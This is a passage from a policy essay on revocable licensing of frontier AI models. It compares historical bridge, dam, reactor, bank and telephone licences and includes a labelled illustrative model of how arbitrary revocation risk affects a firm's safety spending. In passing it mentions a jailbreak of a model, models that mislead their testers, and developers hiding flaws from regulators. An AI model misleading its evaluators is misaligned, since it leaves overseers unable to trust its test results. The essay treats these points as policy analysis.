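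Miller dissented, although he had upheld the repeal in Boston, where the legislature's power was unrestricted. Here Congress had named a condition but never declared that it had been met. He knew of ten drawbridges on the Mississippi that did not seriously hinder boats. He also thought that Congress had meant to pay, since it had asked a court to work out the cost of the changes. Waite could point to the act's reference to the government's liability "if any there be". But Miller's reading is still the more natural one, because Congress had little reason to send the company to court merely to find out whether Congress had the power it had just used. The case shows that a condition in a licence protects the holder very little unless an official has to find, in writing, that it has occurred.

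When Congress legalised a bridge at Wheeling in 1852, it kept no power over it. From 1866 it kept a right to amend its permissions so as to remove material obstructions. In 1869 it added a right to withdraw consent altogether, which Waite thought it had done because this kind of bridge, so far down the Ohio, was "an untried experiment". On the day it approved the Newport bridge, Congress also legalised the Brooklyn Bridge and kept an unlimited power to alter, amend or repeal that permission.

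Congress later kept this power but used it less harshly. Under an 1899 act, the Secretary of War could order the owner of an obstructive bridge to alter it, but had to hear the owner first, specify the changes and allow a reasonable time to make them. Owners still had to pay for the changes, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in *Union Bridge Co. v. United States* (1907). In the Truman-Hobbs Act of 1940, Congress agreed to share the cost for railway bridges. The underlying doctrine survives, and the Court cited the Newport case (as *Bridge Company v. United States*) in *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), when it upheld the Patent Office's power to cancel patents it had granted.

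### Water power on revocable permits

In 1901 Congress authorized the Secretary of the Interior to permit power plants and transmission lines on public land. The statute lets the Secretary or any successor revoke a permit "in his discretion", and provides that a permit does not confer "any right, or easement, or interest" in the land. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1924 that a permit holder's right to use the land continued until the Secretary revoked it.

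Power companies complained that nobody would lend on those terms. A dam takes years to build and decades to pay for itself, and the lender's security was a structure that an official could order out of use without giving a reason. The terms on navigable rivers were hardly better. A company needed an act of Congress for each dam, and under a general law of 1906 Congress kept the right to amend or repeal its consent. In 1910 Congress limited such grants to fifty years and kept the right to end them early for public use by paying the reasonable value of the works but nothing for the grant itself.

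Conservationists had the opposite complaint, that some early grants had been perpetual and had given private owners good sites for free. Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft between them vetoed five dam bills and asked for time limits and charges. Congress argued about the terms from 1913 to 1920.

Some companies built anyway. The judge in *United States v. Colorado Power* found that the company had completed its plant while claiming only the right under the 1901 law. It asserted other rights only long afterwards, and the judge held that it had "never had more than a revocable permit".

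Other dams went unbuilt because officials would not permit them, so lenders' fear of revocation cannot explain their absence. In 1909 a company applied to build a 60-foot dam on the Spokane River. In 1911 the Secretary of the Interior declined to decide on the application, saying that the dam should be higher. In *United States v. Big Bend Transit Co* (1941), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington found that the real reason was that the Secretary disliked the 1905 act that applied and hoped Congress would pass a better one.

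### The terms Congress offered in 1920

The Federal Water Power Act of 1920 created a commission of three cabinet secretaries to license private dams. It gave investors a good deal of what they had asked for:

- A licence could run for up to fifty years.
- The commission could alter it only with the holder's agreement, after public notice.
- Congress kept its right to amend or repeal the Act, but not so as to affect licences already issued. In the bridge cases it had reserved exactly the power that it gave up here.
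- To revoke a licence for breach of its terms, the Attorney General had to sue in a federal district court. The judge could order the holder to comply instead. A judge who did revoke the licence could sell the dam to a buyer, who took over the former holder's rights and duties.

The commission could still cancel the licence of a company that never started building, after giving it notice.

In return the public got a right to buy the dam when the licence expired. The government had to give two years' notice and pay the holder's "net investment", up to the fair value of the property, plus any damage that losing the dam did to the rest of the holder's business. The Department of Energy's annotated text of the *Federal Water Power Act* (1920), which includes later amendments, defines net investment as the actual, legitimate original cost, plus the cost of additions and improvements, minus certain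 reserves and surpluses built up from earnings above a fair return. Suppose a company spent $10 million on a dam and $2 million on improving it, and put $3 million of such excess earnings into its reserves. The government would pay $9 million, or less if the dam was by then worth less, and nothing for the profits the company had hoped to make later.

That formula works only if somebody knows what the dam cost. Congress therefore required each holder to file a sworn statement of its costs after construction and to give the commission's agents access to its books. An AI statute that promised a buy-out price would need the same rule from the first day. The cost of a training run is far harder to reconstruct afterwards, when the developer has an incentive to include failed experiments and shared salaries.

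The commission has long put standard clauses into licences that let it order reasonable changes later, for example to protect fish, after notice and a chance for a hearing. A company that accepts the licence agrees to those changes in advance. The National Hydropower Association, the industry's trade body, still describes the main benefit as certainty, but it goes a little too far in saying that the holder can see its obligations for the whole term and that the regulator cannot change them without its consent.

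Congress also relaxed the rule about going to court. Since 1986 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which took over dam licensing, has been able to revoke a licence itself, after a hearing, if the holder knowingly violated a final order and had reasonable time to comply. In 2018 it revoked the licence of Boyce Hydro, which owned the Edenville Dam in Michigan and had failed for years to enlarge the spillways so that the dam could survive an extreme flood.

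The case against the company was strong and the procedure was careful, but the result was bad. Revocation ended the company's right to generate electricity, and so the income that might have paid for the repair. It also ended federal supervision, because the commission oversees dams through their licences. The state of Michigan became responsible for the safety of the dam, which still held back its lake. In May 2020, after heavy rain, the dam collapsed and about 10,000 people had to leave their homes. A developer that loses its licence likewise still has the model's weights, which a thief could copy, and perhaps less money to guard them. A revocation statute has to keep some authority over the former holder until the weights are secure or destroyed.

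### How much the 1920 Act changed

Applications arrived quickly. *The Operation of the Federal Water Power Act* (1923), a paper in the American Society of Civil Engineers' journal, reported applications for more than 20 million horsepower. That was about 15 million kilowatts, four times the country's hydroelectric capacity in 1920. The paper also reported that most projects then under way were going ahead under the Act, but cautioned that it might be too early to judge the law. By 1940 licensed dams had only 4.4 million horsepower installed, so most of the capacity applied for had not been built under licence.

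The Federal Power Commission (1941), as the licensing body was called, gave figures for the whole period.

| | 1920 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric capacity (million kW) | 3.8 | about 12 |
| All generating capacity (million kW) | 14.4 | over 42 |
| Hydroelectric share | 26% | about 29% |

The tripling of hydroelectric capacity is weak evidence that secure licences encouraged investment, because steam capacity grew almost as fast and a steam plant on private land needed no federal water licence. The government also built some of the new dams itself, so they had no private investors to reassure. Licensed dams had a capacity of about 3.3 million kilowatts in 1940. Even if all of them had been built since 1920, they would account for only two-fifths of the growth in water power.

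Demand for electricity was rising anyway. Factories had run short of it during the First World War, and *Power Output Grows*, a newspaper summary of one of the commission's reports, put national output in 1928 at 126 per cent above that of ten years earlier. Better transmission lines let a company sell power from a remote waterfall to a city 250 miles away, so sites that had been worthless became valuable. Besides making tenure secure, the Act gave companies one body to apply to, where before they had needed a separate act of Congress or a permit from whichever department controlled the land. It also ended the wait for a better law, a wait that had stopped the Spokane dam. Companies went on disputing how far federal jurisdiction reached until the Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority in the New River case of 1940.

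Water power might have lost ground without the Act, because the commission expected steam to take a larger share in 1929 and the best waterfalls close to cities already had plants on them. Taken together, the figures are consistent both with secure tenure having helped and with its having mattered much less than the power companies claimed. The better evidence that it helped is that companies and lenders had asked for these terms for years, and accepted a cap on the buy-out price to get them.

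### Reactor licences

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors. A commercial reactor licence runs for up to forty years and is renewable. Section 186 of the Act lists the grounds on which the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, may revoke it. Three of them are faults: a material false statement in the application, a failure to build or run the plant as the licence requires, and a violation of the Act or the regulations.

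Under the remaining ground, the commission may revoke a licence even if the holder has done nothing wrong, when an inspection, a report or another source reveals conditions that would have justified refusing the licence in the first place. For example, a reactor's owner may lose the licence if geologists find an active earthquake fault under the reactor. Congress therefore let the regulator decide both of the questions that Waite had separated, whether the holder obeyed and whether the original terms were safe enough. But in deciding the second, the regulator must judge the new facts by the standard for granting a licence.

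A statute could allow revocation when testing reveals an ability that would have led the regulator to refuse the licence. This ground would suit AI well, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they release it. It would restrain officials only if the statute also set out what a developer must show to get a licence. If that standard is "the public interest", or is classified, the ground comes close to allowing revocation at will.

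Section 186 also requires the commission to follow the Administrative Procedure Act when it revokes a licence. The commission must generally give written notice and a chance to comply, except in cases of wilful violation or urgent danger. Under section 189, it must grant a hearing to anyone who requests one and whose interest the proceeding may affect, including the plant's owner and neighbours. Under a similar rule for AI, a customer such as Legion LegalTech could have asked Commerce for a hearing before suing.

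The owner of a reactor gets less protection from new rules than the owner of a dam. Section 187 makes every reactor licence subject to later statutes and regulations, whether or not the holder consents. But the commission has limited its own power through a regulation called the backfit rule. Before ordering a change to an existing plant, it must normally show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. It can skip that test when it needs the change to ensure adequate protection of the public. An AI developer would probably value such a rule more than a long licence term, since standards for testing models change much faster than those for dams.

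### Keeping a needed service running

A town may depend on a reactor whose owner deserves to lose its licence. Under section 188, if the commission finds that public convenience and necessity require a plant to keep operating after revocation, it may take possession of the plant and have it run for as long as that need lasts, or until someone gets a new licence. It must first consult the state or federal agency that regulates the plant's electricity business, and the government must pay just compensation for the use.

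A regulator's power to keep a reactor running after revoking its licence makes sense only when the owner was the problem. The regulator can replace managers who falsified records, but if it revoked the licence because the reactor sits on an earthquake fault, continuing to run the reactor would defeat the purpose of revoking it.

This distinction is less sharp for AI, because a model's danger depends heavily on who can use it and for what. Commerce already separated users in this way with its list of approved organisations for Mythos 5. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes does not need it to write code that exploits software flaws, and the operator can block requests for such code or close every other account. A regulator could therefore order most customers off a dangerous model but let the hospital keep using it, with much less risk than before.

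Taking over an AI model would be harder in practice than taking over a reactor. The government could take possession of the weights, but it would also need the software that runs them, many suitable chips and people who understand the system, most of whom work for the developer. A rival company could supply all of these, but the government would then be giving it the developer's most valuable secret. The simplest course is to let the developer keep running the model for listed customers under supervision, and to pay it if the list is too short to cover the cost. If the regulator distrusts the developer too much for that, it will want an outside operator agreed beforehand, with a tested copy of the system.

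The regulator would also have to know who the customers are. It is easy to see which towns a power station supplies, but nobody has a comparable list for a model, which may reach a hospital through two or three other companies' products. A statute could require developers, and the firms that resell their models, to register customers whose work people's lives depend on, and could guarantee those customers a minimum period of service after an order. Users of Fable 5 had no such period in June 2026.

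Another way is to make customers less dependent on any one model. Operators of the American electricity grid have to plan so that the sudden loss of any one large plant does not cause a blackout. Regulators of hospitals and utilities could similarly require a tested fallback for AI models, such as a rival's model or a return to manual work. Customers would have to pay for this every year, but it would also protect them against outages and bankruptcies, which are more likely than revocation. Officials would also find it easier to stop a dangerous model if doing so did not close a hospital's records office.

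### The case for revocable permission

Waite's explanation of the bridge clause is a good reason not to dismiss revocation at will as a mistake that Congress outgrew. Congress did not know how the new type of bridge would affect river traffic, so it could not have written an accurate list of grounds for revocation. If Congress could have given only permanent consent, the cautious choice would have been to refuse. Officials who approve an AI model with unfamiliar abilities have the same problem, and an agency that cannot easily withdraw a licence may take far longer to grant one.

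Investors have also knowingly accepted such terms. The Newport company accepted the clause and finished its bridge, and the Colorado company built on a permit that gave it no protection against the Secretary. Revocable permits continued under the 1901 law long after the 1920 Act took over the licensing of dams. CustomsMobile, which publishes the US Code with notes, records that Congress repealed the law for public lands and national forests only in 1976, and for national parks in 2014. Revocable permits suited telephone lines better than dams, because a line's owner could move the poles and had less to lose.

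In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the nuclear regulator, let a group of companies start building an experimental reactor near Detroit, but put off its final decision on safety until the reactor was ready to run. Three unions sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the permit in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The company built the reactor even though it knew, as Justice William Brennan wrote, that "all its funds may go for naught".

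Justice William O. Douglas, in dissent, thought the risk was less real than it looked. He argued that once a company has spent millions, the momentum is on its side, because no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. The commission did let the reactor run, from 1963. Part of its fuel melted in 1966, and it closed for good in 1972. Nobody can say whether the regulators would have refused if the reactor had not already been built, but Douglas had found the main weakness of revocable permission as a safety measure. Officials may be legally free to end a licence but unable to bring themselves to do it, and this becomes harder as customers and investors come to depend on it.

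How much investors charge for the risk of revocation should depend largely on how long they need to recover their money. A dam's owner needs decades. A frontier model's lead may last only months, so its developer has little use for a fifty-year term, and a promise of even one year without revocation except for cause would cover much of what it stands to lose on that model. The developer's data centres take longer to pay off, but they can run other models. An AI statute could give a new model a short provisional licence, revocable on any reasoned finding of danger, and then a firmer one once testers and customers have had time to learn what the model does. Regulators would then have the widest power to revoke while they know least about the model and before users such as hospitals come to rely on it.

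## Working out what a revocation power does to spending on safety

Supporters of a strong revocation power expect the threat to make a developer careful, because it would lose its business if officials caught it selling something dangerous. Opponents answer that being careful does not protect a developer from an official who dislikes the company or its politics. They expect a developer whose licence officials can revoke at will to take its profits while it can and spend less on anything that pays off later, including safety.

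Both predictions can be right about the same clause, because an official can use a broad power against a dangerous model or against an unpopular company. The clause's effect on safety depends on how much it raises the risk of each use, and a short calculation helps compare the two.

### A firm that may lose its licence

The calculation is the author's own illustration and uses made-up numbers. Suppose a firm earns p a year before paying for safety, and spends s of that on safety. Officials may revoke its licence for unsafe conduct, at a yearly rate L(s) that falls as the firm spends more. They may also revoke it for reasons unrelated to safety, at a yearly rate m, the arbitrary revocation risk. The firm discounts future income at a rate r. If revocation leaves it with nothing, the firm is worth

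V = (p − s) / (r + L(s) + m)

The denominator of the fraction is the discount rate plus the yearly chance that the income will stop. At a discount rate of 10%, an income of $10 billion a year forever is worth $100 billion. If there is also a 20% chance each year that the income will stop, the denominator rises to 30% and the same income is worth only about $33 billion. The risk of losing a licence therefore lowers a firm's value in the same way as a higher interest rate.

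An extra dollar a year spent on safety lowers the yearly rate at which the firm loses V by −L′(s), where L′(s) is the slope of L. The firm therefore keeps adding to its safety budget until −L′(s) × V = 1, when the last dollar reduces its expected yearly loss by exactly a dollar. A higher arbitrary risk does not change the slope, but it lowers V, so the firm has less to lose and spends less on safety.

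Let p be $10 billion, r be 10% and L(s) be 0.2e^(−s), with s in billions of dollars. A firm that spent nothing on safety would lose its licence at a rate of 20% a year, and each extra billion would cut that rate by 63%. If officials never act arbitrarily, the firm spends about $2.56 billion a year on safety and is worth about $64 billion. Its rate of revocation for unsafe conduct is then about 1.6% a year.

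Adding an arbitrary revocation risk of 20% a year reduces the firm's value to about $25 billion. The firm cuts its safety budget to about $1.60 billion, and its yearly chance of revocation for unsafe conduct rises to 4.1%. Officials are no more vigilant than before, so the whole increase comes from the firm behaving less safely.

The last $100 million of the larger budget lowers the yearly chance of losing the licence by about 0.16 percentage points, which is worth $100 million to a firm worth $64 billion. Under the arbitrary risk, the firm would be worth about $24 billion, so the same reduction would be worth less than $40 million, and the managers would cut that spending.

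These figures assume that the firm expects to be in business for a long time. Suppose instead that rivals have a 40% chance each year of making its business worthless. That chance adds to the discount rate, and the firm spends only $1.14 billion on safety even if officials never act arbitrarily. A 10% risk of arbitrary revocation then reduces its spending by 14%, compared with 24% for the long-lived firm. Arbitrary revocation therefore cuts safety spending most at companies that expect to last, which would otherwise spend the most.

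### When wider discretion is worth its cost

Officials who may act only on a fixed list of grounds cannot act on a danger that is not on it. Broad discretion may let them respond to more unsafe conduct. Suppose it doubles their response, so that L(s) is 0.4e^(−s), but also adds an arbitrary revocation risk of 10% a year. The firm then spends $2.56 billion on safety, the same as when officials had a narrower power and never abused it.

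The two results match because, with an L of this shape, spending depends only on the ratio of the officials' response to unsafe conduct (0.2 or 0.4) to r + m, and both doubled here. Broad power raises safety spending only if it increases that response by a larger proportion than it increases r + m. At a discount rate of 10%, five points of arbitrary risk would cancel out a 50% improvement in catching unsafe conduct.

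| Regulator | Yearly revocation rate if the firm spends nothing on safety | Arbitrary revocation risk | Safety spending ($bn) | Firm's value ($bn) | Yearly chance of revocation for unsafe conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only on unsafe conduct | 20% | 0 | 2.56 | 64 | 1.6% |
| Also revokes arbitrarily | 20% | 20% | 1.60 | 25 | 4.1% |
| Has wide discretion | 40% | 10% | 2.56 | 32 | 3.1% |
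| Is reluctant to act | 10% | 0 | 1.95 | 70 | 1.4% |
| Has narrow grounds but more inspectors | 40% | 0 | 3.15 | 58 | 1.7% |

Under wide discretion the firm behaves as safely as it would under a narrow power that nobody abuses, but the firm is worth half as much. A government that relies on wide discretion to make firms safer should expect fewer firms to enter the business. It would do better to catch more unsafe conduct without widening the grounds for revocation, such as by hiring inspectors or requiring developers to submit to tests. In the example, catching more unsafe conduct raises spending on safety to $3.15 billion.

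Wide discretion has one benefit that is not in the table. Taking a dangerous model off the market protects the public, whether or not the threat of revocation changed what anyone spent on safety. For the same underlying behaviour, the firm loses its licence for unsafe conduct about twice as often under wide discretion. If a single missed danger could be catastrophic, those extra revocations may be worth a good deal of lost investment.

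The case of the reluctant regulator matters because officials often hesitate to use a very severe sanction. Examples that fit this pattern are the long delay before Boyce Hydro lost its dam licence, the New York judge's refusal to consider dissolving the National Rifle Association, and Justice Douglas's warning about finished reactors. These examples don't show how often officials hold back.

The effect of holding back is easy to calculate, though. In the example, safety spending falls to $1.95 billion if officials respond to unsafe conduct only half as often. It would fall by the same amount if they responded as often as before but added a 10% annual risk of arbitrary revocation. So a regulator that can only close a company or do nothing may do as much harm by failing to act as another does by revoking licences arbitrarily. Giving it milder sanctions, such as fines or a short suspension,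 makes it more likely to act.

### What the calculation leaves out

The firm in the example has no rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a game between one AI provider and several competing businesses that build on its model and bear the cost of accidents. Competition pushed those businesses to spend more on safety than the amount that maximised the industry's profits. The provider could spend too little, because it did not capture the full benefit of its safety work. A legal minimum raised safety spending, but a strict one cut profits, and Tsoy warns that it might drive the provider out of the market. The game covers everyday failures such as toxic answers and bad advice. It excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main reason people propose licensing frontier developers.

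The firm in the example also has no reputation to protect and cannot be sued. Concern for its reputation or fear of lawsuits would keep it spending on safety even if its licence were worthless, so arbitrary revocation would lower its budget by less than the example suggests. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argued in May that these pressures already achieve most of what a licensing scheme would. His example was Anthropic's decision in April, which no government had required, to keep an earlier version of Mythos from the public after internal tests showed that it could find and exploit software flaws. The decision is good evidence that a developer may give up sales for safety without a licence at stake, but it concerns only one company. The jailbreak of Fable 5 two months later showed that this restraint had not solved the problem.

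The formula also treats safety as a yearly expense that brings its benefit in the same year, but some safety work takes years to produce a benefit. A developer might spend two years finding out why its models mislead their testers, and get nothing for it if officials revoked the licence in the second year. An arbitrary risk of revocation therefore discourages this kind of spending more than the spending in the example.

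Finally, a firm may be able to lower its risk of arbitrary revocation by courting officials, hiring their former colleagues or staying quiet about policies it dislikes. As with safety, it should keep spending on this until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of protection. Where officials have wide discretion, the firm may put lobbyists rather than safety engineers in charge of protecting its licence.

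### Banks with something to lose

The calculation assumes that a firm with more to lose takes fewer risks. Economists have tested this idea on banks for decades under the name of charter value or franchise value. The San Francisco Fed (2024) defines a bank's franchise value as the present value of all its future excess profits. A bank loses that value if it fails, so in theory a bank with a valuable franchise should be more careful. This matters more when the government insures deposits at a fixed price, because the bank's owners keep the gains from a risky loan and pass much of the loss to the insurer, and the value of the charter restrains them.

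*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley 1990) uses this idea to explain why deposit insurance in the United States, which had worked well for most of fifty years, ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley's hypothesis was that growing competition had reduced the value of bank charters, and that banks with less to lose then bought riskier assets and held less capital. An earlier version with the same title (Keeley 1988) describes the data, which cover 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found the expected link between falling charter values and rising risk.

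Later studies have disagreed, and the strongest recent challenge to Keeley's result is *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò, 2025). In its much larger sample of US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, a higher franchise value predicted less capital and a greater risk of insolvency, the opposite of what Keeley found.

De Nicolò also offers reasons why the two could differ. A modern bank's franchise value comes partly from government guarantees and partly from the power to charge high prices. Banks that enjoyed more of either also had higher operating costs, which suggests that some managers spent the extra profit on their own comfort. De Nicolò's theoretical models still contain the incentive that Keeley described, so an individual bank with more to lose has a reason to be careful. But other effects can outweigh that incentive across a whole industry.

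The banking evidence suggests that a secure licence would give an AI developer something to protect, but would not make it careful if the government would rescue it anyway or if it has no serious competitor. Banks also differ from AI developers in who bears the loss. Depositors and insurers had contracts with the bank, and regulators watched its capital, while the victims of a cyberattack by a misused model may have no connection with the developer.

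### Telephone companies and the power to change the terms

The calculation's other assumption is that firms invest less when officials can act against them arbitrarily. The evidence comes mostly from industries with equipment that cannot be moved, such as dams. Once a telephone company has laid its cables, it will keep the service running as long as prices cover the daily costs, even if it never recovers the cost of the cables. A government can therefore please almost every household by holding prices down, and still have a telephone service, at least for some years. Investors expect this, so they stay away or demand their money back quickly. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

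Spiller's *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* compares how three countries tried to deal with this problem. Jamaica tried both a loose licence and a strict one. In 1966 it gave its domestic telephone company a licence that set a maximum profit, left prices to a new commission, and did not specify the terms on which a court could review the commission's decisions. By 1973 to 1975 the combined real return on equity of the country's telephone companies was between -1% and 1%. Service stagnated, and the owners sold the domestic company to the government.

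In 1988 the government wrote much tighter licences as it sold the system back to private owners. The licences ran for 25 years and guaranteed a yearly profit of 17.5% to 20% of shareholders' equity. An arbitrator would settle price disputes, and the company could take the government to the Supreme Court for breaking the terms. The government could not cancel the domestic licence without cancelling the international one, and if it cancelled either it might have to buy the assets at a fair market price.

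Investment then grew quickly. The system's fixed assets grew by 87% after inflation between 1987 and 1991, compared with 23% over the decade from 1975 to 1985. The number of main telephone lines rose by 38% in the same four years.

The licences also gave the company a monopoly and a very good profit, so security of tenure was only one of the changes. Returns had already recovered before 1987, while the government still owned the domestic company, and Japan lent $62 million for equipment. Spiller was unsure whether the expansion could have happened without the sale.

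Spiller's most interesting test used the share price. If investors had expected the government to break the licences, they would have paid less than the shares would be worth if the licences lasted the full 25 years. Using a real discount rate of 19%, Spiller estimated that full-term value at about 21 US cents a share. Cable and Wireless, the British company that ended up owning most of the business, paid about 22 cents in 1989 and 1990. That price is consistent with confidence in the licences, but also with some fear of expropriation. The estimate rises to 37 cents at a discount rate of 15%, and a yearly risk of expropriation has the same effect on the price as adding to the discount rate. Investors who wanted a 15% return and saw a 4% yearly chance of expropriation would therefore have paid about the same price.

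Argentina sold its telephone system in 1990 with much less preparation. The government created the regulator by decree four days before it chose the winning bidders. Companies could appeal the regulator's decisions only to the executive, not to the courts. Only three outside investors wanted to take over the companies. Less than six months after the new owners took control, the government suspended the agreed price increases.

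The owners still did well. They paid roughly $1.25 billion for 60% of the two companies, which by late 1991 had reported combined after-tax profits of about $700 million, before interest and depreciation. According to Spiller, buyers paid less for the companies because they had so little protection, and the government had to let them start with very high telephone prices. The government's freedom to change its mind therefore meant lower sale proceeds for taxpayers and higher prices for customers.

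Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, extended the comparison to five countries: Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They concluded that many kinds of regulation can work if something restrains arbitrary action by officials, and that long-term investment does not happen without such restraint. Five case studies cannot rule out other explanations, but the British case helps to show what kind of restraint is needed. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, reported a jump in investment in Britain, although it has no constitutional protection against changes of policy. Spiller lists Britain among the countries that successfully used licences to restrain officials.

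Firm commitments also have drawbacks. In *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, Spiller and Sampson (1993) acknowledged that Jamaica's licences were widely criticised for protecting a tight monopoly and leaving officials little discretion, but defended them as a second-best answer to the country's political conditions. A regulator of frontier AI could hardly accept terms as rigid, because it would be promising not to react to AI abilities that nobody has seen yet.

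An AI developer is also less exposed to hold-up than a telephone company, because its chips can run other models. Spiller thought businesses with general-purpose equipment or foreign customers needed fewer safeguards. Foreign customers did not protect Anthropic in June 2026, because Lutnick's order cut them off.

### Wind farms in states that had changed their minds

The best statistical evidence on how unreliable policy affects investment comes from American electricity. Many states have a renewable portfolio standard, a rule that utilities must get a set share of their power from sources such as wind and solar. A wind farm built to meet the standard is worth much less if the state drops it. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, tested whether companies built less in states that had already repealed a different energy policy. Between 1996 and 2001, twenty-four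 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them. Companies might reasonably have thought a state that had done this was more likely to drop its renewable standard too.

*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio 2011), an earlier version of the work, makes the basic comparison using data on new plants from 1990 to 2010.

| New renewable capacity per state (megawatts a year) | Before the standard | After the standard | Increase |
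|---|---|---|---|
| States with no repeal | 28 | 204 | 176 |
| States that had repealed restructuring | 45 | 108 | 63 |

The gap remained when Fabrizio controlled for electricity prices, population, politics and differences between states. The standard had a statistically significant effect only in states without a repeal, though the repealing states' standards were no weaker. Companies' response to unmet demand from the surrounding region, rather than from within the state, was about the same in both groups of states. This is what one would expect if companies distrusted a particular state government, since a wind farm can sell across the border.

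Fabrizio listed the small number of states as a limitation, and the comparison relies on only 26 yearly observations from repealing states after they had adopted a standard. Holburn (2012) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to Holburn, companies in Texas had built far more renewable capacity by 2010 than the state's target for 2015, while Ontario had barely reached half of its target for 2010. Holburn attributes part of the difference to greater regulatory risk in Ontario but accepts that economic, social and environmental factors may also explain some of it.

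None of these studies, including those on telephones, measured spending on safety. Repealing a law also affects every company alike, whereas revocation affects one licence holder at a time. The studies do support the assumption that companies use a government's past reversals to predict future ones, and they are consistent with the modest effect that secure licences may have had on dam building after 1920. AI companies making such predictions would now also consider the power reserved in Lutnick's letter of 30 June.

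### What AI companies and investors said

No published study appears to measure how the shutdown of June 2026, or the threat of another, affected any developer's safety spending. Such a study would be hard to do because the same staff often make a model refuse harmful requests and make it more useful, so a company could move money between the two without outsiders noticing. There is a good deal of commentary and a little evidence from developers' observable behaviour.

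Most of the comment comes from people with an interest in the outcome. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed in April, supported Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. The groups, which represent companies that use Anthropic's products, warned that companies will "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk. They wrote this two months before the shutdown, and their prediction covers government contracts but not how much companies will spend on safety.

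After the shutdown, the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told NPR that a company which finds the United States unwelcoming "is going to go elsewhere" (Shivaram, 2026, *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation*). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that officials' readiness to remove the best American models from foreign use had undercut their own programme for exporting American AI. Both commented four to six days after the order, when neither had any data.

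The think tanks' complaint about unclear standards is more useful, because it bears directly on the incentive to be safe. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), nobody knows what a developer must do to get a model approved, and the administration itself does not seem to know. The Cato Institute, a libertarian body that opposes AI licensing, made the same criticism after the models came back. If they are right, unclear standards do more damage than an occasional unfair decision would. A developer that cannot tell which precautions will satisfy officials does not make its licence more secure by taking more of them. To that developer, losing its licence for unsafe conduct is as arbitrary as losing it out of spite. Officials can reduce that risk by publishing a standard, without giving up any of their power.

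### What they did

Anthropic's new classifier, the clearest change in behaviour, supports the view that threats make companies careful. The Cato Institute noted that the restored Fable 5 sent more requests to weaker models than before. With its main product switched off, the company had a strong reason to fix the fault that officials had complained about. But it was responding to an actual shutdown and fixing a single known weakness, so the change is little evidence of whether it now spends more or less on looking for unknown weaknesses.

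OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was also a response to official pressure. A developer that agrees to a slower launch gives testers more time, which helps safety. It also gives up some income, which lowers the value of the licence it is protecting.

Shares in the company behind the Chinese model developer Zhipu rose by as much as 48% on the following Monday, and those of its rival MiniMax by nearly 8%, according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic Fights to Bring Most Powerful AI Models Back Online*. Investors may have expected customers to move to suppliers whose models Washington could not switch off. One day of trading in two companies is weak evidence, and other news may have contributed. If customers do move some of their business, American developers will earn less, and in the calculation lower income reduces safety spending, as does a higher arbitrary risk.

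Anthropic's own investors gave no such signal. Nine days after the order, Gold (2026), in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*, described the company as worth nearly a trillion dollars and about to go public. Its shares were not publicly traded at the time, so that figure does not show how much, if at all, the shutdown had reduced its value.

### Telling the regulator about a dangerous flaw

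A developer can lower its chance of revocation by fixing a flaw or by hiding it from officials. The calculation covered only the first option. If officials rely on what companies volunteer, a severe threat may make companies secretive as well as careful. The Atlantic Council raised this worry about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. Companies may stop sharing information with the centre if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. The Council therefore recommended that the thresholds for reviewing a model should not depend on information that companies choose to give.

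The made-up numbers show why a secure licence does not solve this problem. Suppose that reporting a flaw raises the chance of a shutdown that ends the business by one percentage point. For the firm worth $64 billion, the report has an expected cost of $640 million. For the firm worth $25 billion, under a regulator that also revokes arbitrarily, the expected cost is $250 million. The firm with the more valuable licence spends more on finding flaws but also has a stronger reason not to report them.

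Government testers had reportedly approved Anthropic's Fable 5, but this did not protect it from the order, which began with a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found. Other developers might respond by restricting what outside researchers may test, or whom they may tell, without changing how they deal with the government.

So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have given the US government more information when the alternative was losing or delaying a product. Officials could see that they were getting more material, but they could not tell whether the companies were leaving anything out.

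One reported change did reduce disclosure. In September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that the British government's model-testing body would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The reported reason was a request from the White House, so the episode is not evidence that companies hide flaws for fear of a shutdown. It does suggest another drawback of an open-ended power over developers. Officials may be able to influence which other governments see a model without exercising that power, and Britain's testers might have caught something the American ones missed.

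A statute can protect disclosure without giving developers immunity. If a company could keep a model on sale by reporting its faults first, it would have an incentive to release early and report problems promptly. Officials also cannot ignore a grave danger just because the developer reported it. A workable rule would give a developer that reports a flaw itself a fixed time to repair it, and would let officials stop the model at once only if they would have done so on the same facts from any other source. A developer that knowingly concealed a flaw would lose the repair period, making it riskier to hide a flaw than to report it.

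## Choosing the grounds for revocation

Protecting developers that report their own flaws works only if a statute also specifies which flaws, and what other conduct, a regulator can revoke a licence for.

### Fault and danger

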